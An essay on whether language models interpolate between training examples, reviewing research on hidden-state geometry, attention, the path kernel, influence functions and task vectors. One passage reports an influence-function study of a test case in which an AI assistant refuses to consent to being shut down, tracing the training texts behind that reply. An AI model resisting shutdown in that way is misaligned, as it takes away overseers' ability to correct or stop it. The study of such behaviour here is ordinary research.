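After the first layer, a hidden state reflects the surrounding text as well as its own token. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2025), Sarfati, Liu and colleagues followed these states through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of passages of 50 tokens and recorded the hidden state of each passage's last token after every layer. The paths these states traced from layer to layer formed a tight bundle instead of spreading through the space.

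To find out how many dimensions mattered, the researchers kept only the K directions in which the states varied most at each layer, and compared the model's predictions with the originals. With K = 256, the difference was about 10% of the usual difference between predictions for unrelated texts. The important directions turn slowly from layer to layer, so the whole path uses all 1,024 dimensions even though each layer needs about a quarter of them. They therefore describe the paths as lying on a curved manifold of about 256 dimensions. When they reset the model's weights to random values, the paths became straight and nearly parallel, so the bundle's shape comes from training.

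This is good evidence that text occupies a small part of latent space, as the manifold hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't show that one text changes gradually into another. The curvature describes how the whole bundle of paths turns through the layers, and Sarfati and colleagues suggest that meaning may lie in how individual paths differ from the average. They also ran random strings of tokens through the model. These followed a path right beside that of real text, but a simple classifier could tell the two apart at every layer, so a fairly short distance in this space can separate meaningful text from nonsense.

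Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested the space between texts more directly in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer, moved gradually from one to the other and measured the model's output. They found stable regions, within which small moves hardly changed the output, separated by boundaries where small moves changed it a lot. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary.

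This evidence supports half of Chollet's claim. Nearby points usually mean nearly the same thing, unless a boundary runs between them. But a midpoint usually behaves like one of the two endpoints. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models, so training seems to make blending less gradual. But these paths were straight, so Chollet could again object that they leave the manifold. A fairer test would follow a curve that the model has learned.

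### The circle of weekdays

The best-known curve of this kind is a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week around it in calendar order, and do the same with the months. They also reported that phrases such as "early morning" shifted a day's position towards the day before, as if the circle represented continuous time.

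In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through the weekday positions and pushed hidden states along it. The model's predictions changed smoothly and in order. When they pushed along a straight line instead, the predictions jumped from one endpoint to the other. This is close to what Chollet would expect.

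Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, used the same kind of curve and found that much of the smoothness depended on where in the model they applied the push. Wurgaft and colleagues had pushed near the output, where a change in the hidden state turns almost directly into a change in probabilities. Gupta and colleagues pushed at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect much later, at layer 28. Equal steps along the curve had little effect near a weekday and a large effect between weekdays, so the output changed in seven jumps.

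They then tested whether the gaps between weekdays represented anything. If the point midway between Monday and Tuesday meant late on Monday, moving there should change the hour the model predicted. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the weekday halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally strong push along a separate early-to-late direction changed it by one to two hours. The shifts Engels and colleagues had found were real but small, at most about 6 degrees for clock times, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Adding "very rainy" produced shifts of a similar size.

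The midpoint did not represent doubt between two days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the hidden state stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. When the odds were even, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre. In ordinary web text, context moved the hidden states for all seven weekdays together, and subtracting this shared movement left seven separate clusters.

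This is the most direct evidence against meaningful midpoints, but it covers only weekdays, which are separate things. Colours might behave differently. The scores of the weekday names also account for much, but not all, of the jumping. The researchers caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model normally uses.

The circle could still be useful for calculation, since going round it leads from Sunday back to Monday. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to work out which day comes a given number of days after another. But Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Feucht and colleagues report that Llama solves such problems by ordinary base-10 addition. They also cite work showing that patterns in the training data can produce a circle. If the words that appear around "Monday" resemble those around "Tuesday", the two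 days will end up close together for the same reason that "coffee" and "tea" do.

### A curve that measures lines

The purpose of the curve is clearer in Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many documents break each line before it exceeds a fixed number of characters. To predict the break, a model must estimate, from tokens alone, how long the current line is, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this for widths from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line.

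The researchers averaged the model's hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a single twisting curve with neighbouring counts next to each other. The model has ten features that each respond to a range of counts, and a blend of the two or three active ones approximates any point on the curve well. Positions between known points on this curve do have intermediate meanings.

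The line width lies on a similar curve. An attention head multiplies the vector for the current count, c(i), by one matrix and the vector for the width, w(k), by another, and then takes their dot product:

score(i, k) = (Q c(i)) · (K w(k)).

The two matrices twist the curves so that the score is highest when i is slightly less than k, which is when the line is nearly full. Multiplying the plain numbers would not work, because 40 characters out of 50 and 20 out of 100 both give 2,000, but only the first line is nearly full. Several heads respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line, and together they estimate how many characters remain. Later, the model compares this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write. When the researchers replaced the part of the hidden state that carries the count with the average for a different count, the model changed its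 prediction about whether to break the line.

The model therefore computes with positions on the curve, using them as inputs to something like a subtraction followed by a comparison, and the same procedure works across the whole range of widths. A continuous space is thus compatible with a learned procedure as well as with looking up similar examples. The procedure may still be approximate. Simple classifiers trained to read the count from an early layer were typically off by about five characters, which fits Chollet's expectation that models approximate algorithms. Other models place numbers on a helix, which affects how they add.

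### From probabilities to words

The probabilities change continuously with the last hidden state, but the program that runs the model must choose a single token, and that choice can change abruptly. Suppose the program always takes the most probable token, and "yes" has a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49. A tiny change in the hidden state can make "no" more probable. The chosen word then becomes part of the input, and the model continues with reasons for that answer. Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities makes the average over many replies change gradually, but each reply still contains one word or the other.

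Continuity is therefore strongest inside the model, for quantities that vary by degrees, such as the length of a line. At the input, models respond sensibly to many blends, though the table of tokens is irregular and the changes are often steep. At the output, only the probabilities are continuous. The experiments mostly show a boundary between two texts with different meanings, and since boundaries sharpen with model size, larger models may well blend less than the small ones in these studies. Chollet's claim that nearby texts get similar treatment is better supported than his idea of retrieving something new from between two entries. The claim could be true even if the midpoints have no meaning, because a model could still base its answers on the training examples most like the prompt.

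## Predictions as weighted sums of training examples

In the most literal version of the view, a model's output is a weighted mixture of things it saw in training, with the most weight on the most similar ones. Some statistical methods work exactly this way. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* gives the general form, called a linear smoother:

prediction at x = w(x, x₁) y₁ + w(x, x₂) y₂ + … + w(x, x_n) y_n

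Here y₁ to y_n are the training answers, and the weight w(x, x_j) is how much the answer for x_j counts at x. In the nearest-neighbour method, the closest example has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. The weights depend on the inputs and not on the answers, so doubling one training answer doubles its contribution and leaves the others unchanged.

Language models contain a formula that looks a lot like this one, and a 2020 theorem appears to extend it to everything they do.

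### Attention averages over the prompt

An attention head, one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer, multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices. This gives the token a query q, a key k and a value v. The head then compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far:

a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q · k_i / √d)

output = Σ a_j v_j

The number d is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with the size of the model. The weights a_j are positive and add up to 1.

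Suppose the text is "cold green tea" and the model is at "tea". With invented scores and values, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 4) |
| green | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| tea | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The output is 0.245 × (0, 4) + 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or about (2.75, 1.07). This point lies inside the triangle whose corners are the three values, so attention interpolates even by the strict convex-hull definition. Gray (2026) notes in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* that Tsai and colleagues described attention as a kernel smoother in 2019.

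But the average is over the words in the prompt, "cold", "green" and "tea", not over training documents. Training affects the result only through the three matrices, so we can't tell from the attention formula whether a model answers by mixing similar training examples.

The layer as a whole doesn't stay an average either, because the feed-forward network transforms the result. Suppose two tokens each carry a 0 or a 1, and attention weights them equally. Their average m is 0, 0.5 or 1. A feed-forward network with two units can then compute

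max(0, 2m) − max(0, 4m − 2),

which is 0 when m is 0, 1 when m is 0.5, and 0 again when m is 1. This is exclusive or, computed exactly from an average. Gray gives a construction for any rule of this kind on three neighbouring bits, using a single standard transformer layer.

### The path kernel

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) expresses a trained model's prediction as a sum over training examples. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, changes the network in small steps. Every training example contributes to each step, and the step also changes the model's predictions for other inputs. Adding up the changes that each example caused gives the final prediction.

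The simplest case is a model with one weight, y = w × x, that starts at w = 0. Let the only training example be the input 2 with the correct answer 6, and let the step size be 0.1. The gradient of the output, which is how fast it changes as w changes, equals the input. With squared error, the first step raises w by 0.1 × 6 × 2 = 1.2. The prediction for the input 3 therefore rises by

0.1 (step size) × 6 (error on the example) × (3 × 2) (product of the two gradients) = 3.6.

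Domingos's theorem does this for any number of weights and examples, with infinitely small steps:

y(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

The new input is x, the model's output for it is y(x), and the sum runs over all training examples xᵢ. The gradient ∇y(x) lists, for each weight, how fast the output for x would change if that weight rose. The dot product of two gradients is large when the same changes to the weights would move both outputs in the same direction. The integral adds up these dot products along the path the weights follow during training, so Domingos calls K the path kernel. With squared error, aᵢ is the model's average remaining error on example i during training. The last term, b, is the model's output for x before training.

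Domingos concludes that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, which store training examples and predict by comparing new inputs with them. He also doubts the common view that deep learning works by discovering new representations of the data. If he is right, Chollet's second claim holds for every network trained this way.

The main objection is that the weights aᵢ depend on the query. Each aᵢ is an average that gives more weight to the moments in training when x and xᵢ had similar gradients, so a different x produces a different aᵢ. In an ordinary kernel machine, each aᵢ is the same for every query. Domingos acknowledges the difference but considers it minor, while *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) says it is still under discussion whether these models are kernel machines at all. Domingos also gives a version in which every aᵢ is −1, but this only moves the errors into the kernel,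 so the "similarity" between a query and a training example depends partly on the example's correct answer.

The kernel is also a result of training. In a deep network the gradients change as the weights change, and the path the weights take depends on all the training examples together. Removing one document could therefore change how similar two others are under the kernel, which can't happen in a nearest-neighbour method with a fixed distance.

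Most importantly for Chollet's claim, two inputs can count as similar in this sense without resembling each other. In the one-weight model, the product of the gradients for 30 and 2 is 60, while for 2 and itself it is 4, so 30 counts as more similar to 2 than 2 itself does. Domingos's example is a sine wave, whose peaks have similar gradients however far apart they are. The theorem would apply equally to a network that copied its training examples and to one that had learned an exact method for addition, so it doesn't show that surface likeness drives a model's answers.

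The proof also doesn't cover the variants of gradient descent that developers normally use to train language models. Domingos extends it to training on random batches of examples but leaves other variants as an open problem.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

Researchers can instead look for the training documents behind a particular answer. The obvious method is to search the training text for it, but finding a match proves less than it seems to. Many models can count from 1 to 1,000, and they could do so without ever having seen that exact sequence. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model trained on a string with one trained on everything else:

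memorisation = (best loss without the string − loss with it) / best loss without the string

If a model's loss on a string is 2.0 when trained without the string and 0.5 when trained with it, the score is 0.75. If the model does just as well without training on the string, the score is zero, because it learned from other text how to produce the string. Ghosh and colleagues find that measures based only on whether a model can reproduce its training text greatly exaggerate memorisation.

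Retraining a large model once for every document would cost far too much. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended them to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The formula is

influence of document z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

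where f is a measure of the answer, such as the logarithm of its probability, and L(z) is the model's loss on the document. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would most disturb the model's other predictions. A positive score means that giving the document more weight in training should make the answer more probable. Without H⁻¹, the formula is essentially the dot product inside the path kernel, taken only at the end of training.

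These scores are rough. The formula assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, but developers don't train language models that way. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the scores as the effect of small adjustments around the finished model. They expect the method to miss how complex circuits form, where a circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests, partly because a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. A ranking of documents by influence is therefore tentative and needs checking, preferably by retraining the model.

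Even so, Grosse and colleagues found that very different training passages influenced small and large models. In one test case, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of tokens with the exchange, such as "continue existing", and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top passages included a science-fiction scene in which a computer asks its crew to stay and a story about a man close to death in a desert. These shared the theme of survival with the reply but few of its words.

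A passage's influence also depended on the order of its phrases, not just on its meaning. It was significant only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, and it fell almost to zero when the order was reversed. So "The capital of France is Paris" should help a model complete "The capital of France is", but "Paris is the capital of France" should hardly help, even though the two sentences mean the same thing.

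### Documents with answers and documents with methods

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) bears most directly on Chollet's claim. The study used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and ranked five million training documents of 512 tokens each (about 2.5 billion tokens in total) by their influence on each model's answers. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points.

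The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question to see whether they contained the answer.

| Questions whose answer was in the top 500 documents | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, the researchers counted an answer even if its steps were in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in documents that were among the five million but outside the top 500.

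The slope of a line through two points is (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). Documents that showed how to calculate it, in mathematics or in code, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line from any two points.

A document's influence on one slope question predicted its influence on slope questions with different numbers. There was no such correlation for most pairs of factual questions, and mostly none among control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. The layout of the steps accounted for some of the correlation, but Ruis and colleagues attribute most of it to the shared procedure.

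Worked answers didn't dominate the rankings, though they should have if a model answered slope questions by blending the answers to similar ones. The result fits Chollet's idea of vector programs better than his phrase "crude interpolation", since a program learned from examples of a method can work on numbers that appear in none of the examples. Closeness to the question still seems to have mattered somewhat. Ruis and colleagues had another model describe the influential documents. For the sums, it often reported similar arithmetic on much larger or smaller numbers, but for the slopes and equations it often reported similar operations on similar numbers.

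The sample was also a small part of the training data, so the models may have depended on rare documents outside it that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and documents showing the method ranked high, which supports their view. However, in the larger model, the top documents held a larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. This is odd if reasoning draws on a broader base, though the researchers say it could be noise. They also left out the models' attention weights and later fine-tuning, and they did not retrain either model without the slope documents.

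### Checking influence by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that earlier studies, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, never verified that highly ranked documents had the property the model needed. To check this, they trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carried a given fact or grammatical pattern. They then took the cases that only the model trained on those sentences got right and tested whether influence functions could find the sentences.

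The results were mixed. Up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences for the pattern "there are" followed by a word such as "few" contained that pattern. The best figure for reflexives such as "himself" was 30%, though many of the other sentences had something relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". The best figure for facts was 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a step in the calculation that favours very short texts.

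A model's grasp of a fact may therefore depend on many sentences that never state it, which complicates the factual half of the contrast. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) also found that documents stating a fact had much less effect on the model's answer than the documents its method ranked highest, although the two groups overlapped more in larger and better-trained models. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. This small drop doesn't show that the removed sentences were useless, because the filters may have missed some sentences and a model can sometimes guess a common name.

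Ranking errors are less likely to explain the finding about reasoning. They could hide answers to both kinds of question, but they would be unlikely to put the slope formula near the top for question after question.

*DATE-LM* (2025) is more favourable to attribution. Earlier comparisons often found that a plain search for shared words was better than attribution at locating documents that contained the relevant facts. *DATE-LM* puts this down to the overlap in wording between questions and documents in those tests. In its own test, attribution did better than word search, and removing the examples that attribution found changed the models' factual predictions the most.

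The clearest retraining experiment is in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studied 15 grammatical patterns in five small models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, the researchers set aside the sentences that directly contained it and selected the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest. One pattern appears in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", where the last word must agree with "patients" rather than the nearer "couch". An influential sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It also has a verb with a subject and a reflexive object, but it lacks a clause like "who can sell some couch", which makes the first sentence difficult.

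They then trained the models again without the 60,000 sentences. For every pattern and every model, accuracy on the pattern fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary also lowered accuracy less. The effect was specific to the pattern, since removing the sentences chosen for a different pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

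The influential sentences were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar in vocabulary to the test sentences as the random ones were. But in the 11 patterns where the researchers could compare structure, the influential sentences met the pattern's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones. The exact figures may not carry over to a chatbot, because these models have only 67 million weights and the largest drops were generally in patterns they had barely learned. The direction matches the findings of Grosse and colleagues, whose larger models depended even less on shared words.

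Useful training text can also come from a different subject. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that examples from each of mathematics and programming helped with the other, especially hard mathematics and easy code. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested this kind of transfer directly by training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics. The early training improved later learning, although the two kinds of data shared no subject matter.

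### What "similar" has to mean

Chollet claims that outputs derive from similar training examples. Whether this is true depends on what "similar" means. If it means sharing words, the evidence is mostly against the claim, except in small models and for some facts. The claim fits the evidence better if it means sharing a subject, but that doesn't explain why training on code helps with mathematics. If it means having similar gradients, the claim is true of practically any network trained by gradient descent, but it can't be used to predict which prompts will fail.

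The claim is easiest to defend if two texts count as similar when the same structure or method applies to both. A page that calculates the slope between two other points is then similar to a new slope problem, whatever its numbers. But the two are similar because one rule solves both, so a model that treats them as similar has learned at least part of that rule. Similarity would then no longer be an alternative to structured generalisation, which is success that comes from a learned rule or a recombination of parts.

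Gray gives a small example of this, using a task where every nearest neighbour of a missing case has the wrong answer. A nearest-neighbour method always failed on that case when applied to the raw input, but was right 72% to 100% of the time when applied to the hidden states of transformers that had learned the task. The cases became similar in a way that helped predict the answer only after the network had processed them.

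Dai and colleagues used grammatical conditions to fix the relevant structure in advance, and a similar test is possible for slopes. Researchers could train one model without the pages that explain the formula and another without an equal number of pages of worked answers for nearby points. If removing the nearby answers did more harm, that would be good evidence for the literal version of the view.

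## How one model performs many tasks

The evidence on slope questions suggests that a model learns methods as well as answers from its training text. Chollet would call these methods vector programs, and he uses them to explain how a single model can translate, summarise and write code.

### Programs and addresses

Chollet describes these programs as "mined from human-generated data" in an October 2023 post, reproduced in The Decoder's *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program*. Next-token training doesn't label tasks, but ordinary text contains many examples of them. A page that lists English words beside French ones contains translation, and a forum thread where someone corrects a clumsy sentence contains editing. A model predicts such text better if its weights can produce the translation or correction from the original, so training favours weights that do this.

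In word2vec, a function of this kind was a single vector, such as the one that gives "cats" when added to "cat". A language model has many layers, so its functions can be far more complicated. Chollet writes one of them as `write_this_in_style_of_shakespeare`, which takes a poem as input.

Suppose a user types "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare" and pastes one in. In Chollet's analysis, "rewrite this in the style of" is the program key, which points to a location in the space of programs, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are the program's inputs. A different poem would be a new input to the same program, but replacing "rewrite" with "translate" would make the prompt point to a different program.

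The essay is inconsistent about where the program ends and the input begins. Shakespeare is part of the function's name in one passage and an input in another. A model could learn a Shakespeare program from imitations of Shakespeare. A program that accepts any author has to identify what is distinctive about that author's writing, so it might also work for someone nobody has imitated. That would be closer to a general skill than to a stored item. We can't tell from the database comparison which kind of program training produces.

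Chollet also holds that the space of programs is continuous, so similar prompts retrieve similar programs. "Lyrically rephrase this text in the style of" should retrieve a program that behaves almost like the first one. He therefore describes prompt engineering, or trying out different wordings, as a search for the best location in that space.

*Deep Learning with Python* gives an example prompt that draws on two stored items, "How do you sort a list in Python? Answer like a pirate." The question retrieves a piece of knowledge, and the instruction retrieves a style program. The model must do more than look up both items, because it must also run the program on the knowledge. That looks like the recombination that the book says classic deep learning models can't do. Chollet could answer that a style program accepts any text, so running it on an explanation of sorting is ordinary use, but then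 the program must already have been general.

### A task as a single vector

If a prompt consists of a key and an input, researchers should be able to find the key inside the model and separate it from the input. Two groups reported doing this in October 2023.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model's output can be split up like this:

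T(S, x) = f(x; θ(S))

Here S is the set of examples in the prompt, x is the new case and T is the model's usual output. The task vector θ depends only on the examples, and f applies it to the new case. Attention can reach both the examples and the new case at every layer, so nothing in the design guarantees such a split. The researchers forced one:

1. They ran a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and copied the hidden state of the last arrow at a middle layer. "Plum" was only a placeholder.
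2. They ran "Corn →" without any examples and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the copied one.
3. They let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and checked whether the answer was "Yellow".

Across 18 tasks and several open models, inserting the vector kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the vector, accuracy was only 10% to 20%. The vector also overrode examples of a different task. When the examples showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet but the researchers inserted the vector for capitalizing a letter, the model gave the capital letter 77% of the time.

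Vectors from different examples of the same task formed a cluster, and tasks of the same type, such as two kinds of translation, lay near each other. This fits Chollet's claim that similar prompts lead to similar locations. The researchers could also partly interpret some vectors by converting them into probabilities over tokens. For the French-to-English translation vector, "English" was among the top ten tokens, though the word never appeared in the prompt.

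In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that represent the task. They gave models examples with shuffled answers, so that the prompt no longer showed a task. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on correctly paired examples, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 448 attention heads, they chose the ten heads with the largest effect and added up their average outputs to get what they called a function vector.

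Adding this vector to a prompt without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the largest Llama 2 model. These tests used only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With the one for English-to-French translation, GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

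The vector seems to start a calculation rather than contain the answer. It had little effect when the researchers added it in the late layers, where too few layers remained to complete the calculation. The vector for opposites also can't be a fixed step in the space of words, like word2vec's plural vector. If adding v to "hot" gave "cold" and adding v to "cold" gave "hot", then 2v would be zero, and so would v. This makes the vectors better evidence for the comparison with an address than word arithmetic is.

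### Adding and blending tasks

Function vectors can sometimes be combined. Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and built a vector for giving the capital of the last country from three simpler ones:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

"First copy" repeats the first item, "last copy" repeats the last item, and "first capital" gives the capital of the first country. They built vectors for other tasks in the same way. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy.

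| Task | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector taken from examples of the task | Vector built by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the last country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Last word, capitalised | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| French for the last word | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Opposite of the last word | 25% | 2% | 7% |

The sum did better than the examples themselves for capitals but mostly failed for French and opposites, so this kind of arithmetic works for only some tasks.

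To explain such limits, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts like a single example made by blending all the examples in the prompt. From one example with input x̄ and output ȳ, a simplified transformer can learn only a matrix W that maps every input to a multiple of ȳ.

Such a matrix can't swap two different vectors unless they are exact opposites. Suppose Wx = y and Wy = x. Both results are multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Then Wy = c · Wx = c²x. Since Wy = x, c is 1 or −1. The conjecture therefore predicts that a single task vector can turn small letters into capitals, or capitals into small letters, but can't do both, depending on the input. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama 7B with ten examples.

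| Task | Examples in the prompt | One task vector |
|---|---|---|
| a → A | 100% | 91% |
| A → a | 100% | 99% |
| a → A and A → a | 100% | 55% |
| Singular to plural and back | 76% | 51% |
| Opposites | 83% | 73% |

The vector often produced the right letter in the wrong case. It did better on opposites, which is mathematically possible if a model represents a word and its opposite by roughly opposite vectors. With the full prompt, the model solved the letter task perfectly, so it must be using more information from the examples than one vector carries, even if one vector can identify a simple function well.

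Later work has made this evidence more precise but has not settled how general it is. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors and task vectors carry similar information and work mainly at certain tokens, such as the colon before an answer. It also reports failing to get function vectors to work in Google's Gemma 3 models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) looks for the relevant heads without intervening on each one, by measuring how far their output on a task departs from their usual output on ordinary text. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) still describes the claim that a small set of heads carries the task as a hypothesis.

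### Inferring the task

Another line of research treats in-context learning as working out which known task the examples come from. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a model learns to do this because documents stay on a subject. To predict the rest of a document, it helps to infer what the document is about, and a prompt's examples also have something in common. In symbols:

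p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, new case) × p(task | examples), with the sum running over all known tasks.

Suppose a model can perform two tasks, naming a country's largest city and naming its capital, and starts with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for them. The example "France => Paris" fits both tasks equally, so it leaves these probabilities unchanged. "Australia => Canberra" might have a probability of 0.9 if the task is capitals and 0.05 if it is largest cities, since people sometimes mistake Canberra for the largest city. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for capitals and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for largest cities, so the probability of capitals rises to 0.27 / 0.305, or about 89%. For "Turkey =>", the model would then give Ankara about eight times the probability of Istanbul.

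Xie and colleagues found in-context learning in small models trained on artificial text with this kind of structure. Like large language models, these models were sensitive to the order of the examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a similar account for large models.

This is close to Chollet's third claim, that examples select a function the model already had. It also implies that a task that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however many examples the prompt contains. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) likewise distinguishes learning a new task from recovering one from training. Experiments with capitals and opposites can't show which of the two is happening, because those tasks surely appear many times in a language model's training data.

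### Three ways to answer

A small example shows how retrieval, blending and a general learning procedure would differ. Suppose a model was trained on only two functions, y = x and y = 3x. A model that retrieves picks whichever function better fits the examples it is given. A model that blends takes a weighted average of the two, with positive weights that add up to 1. A model with a general learning procedure works out the slope from the examples.

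| Examples in the prompt follow | Retrieval | Blending | Learning procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x | y = x or y = 3x | y = 2x | y = 2x |
| y = 4x | y = 3x | y = 3x | y = 4x |

Nobody can list all the tasks in a large model's training text, so researchers have run this kind of test on small transformers trained only on numbers.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on functions of the form

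y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Each prompt used a new random list of weights w and gave several inputs with their answers, followed by an input without an answer. Least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, can determine the function exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of about 1. Averaging the answers of the nearest examples in the prompt did far worse.

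The researchers also calculated that retrieving the best of the 32 million functions used in training would have given an error of about 0.2. A version trained on only 10,000 functions performed about as well as the original, though the best of those would have given an error of about 0.5. Blending functions would not help much, because the examples contained no noise, and a blend weighted by fit would give nearly all its weight to the best single function. Explaining the result therefore requires some procedure that finds the function's weights from the examples. Models of the same design also learned other kinds of function when trained on them, including small decision trees.

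### How many training tasks it takes

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked when such a procedure appears. They used functions with eight weights, added noise to the answers and controlled how many different functions the model met in training. They then compared the model with two formulas. The first blends the training functions:

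ŵ = Σ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here w⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of weights of training function i, Eᵢ is that function's total squared error on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second formula, ridge regression, is a version of least squares that allows for noise. It uses no training functions.

Applied to the example above, with σ² = 0.25, the formulas give clearly different answers. Let the prompt contain the pair x = 1, y = 4. The function y = x has a squared error of 9 and y = 3x has one of 1, so their weights are in the ratio e⁻¹⁸ to e⁻² and the blend is almost exactly y = 3x. More examples of y = 4x only make it more certain of the wrong slope. Ridge regression with one weight estimates the slope as

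Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

which is 4 / 1.25 = 3.2 after one such pair and 40 / 10.25, or about 3.9, after ten.

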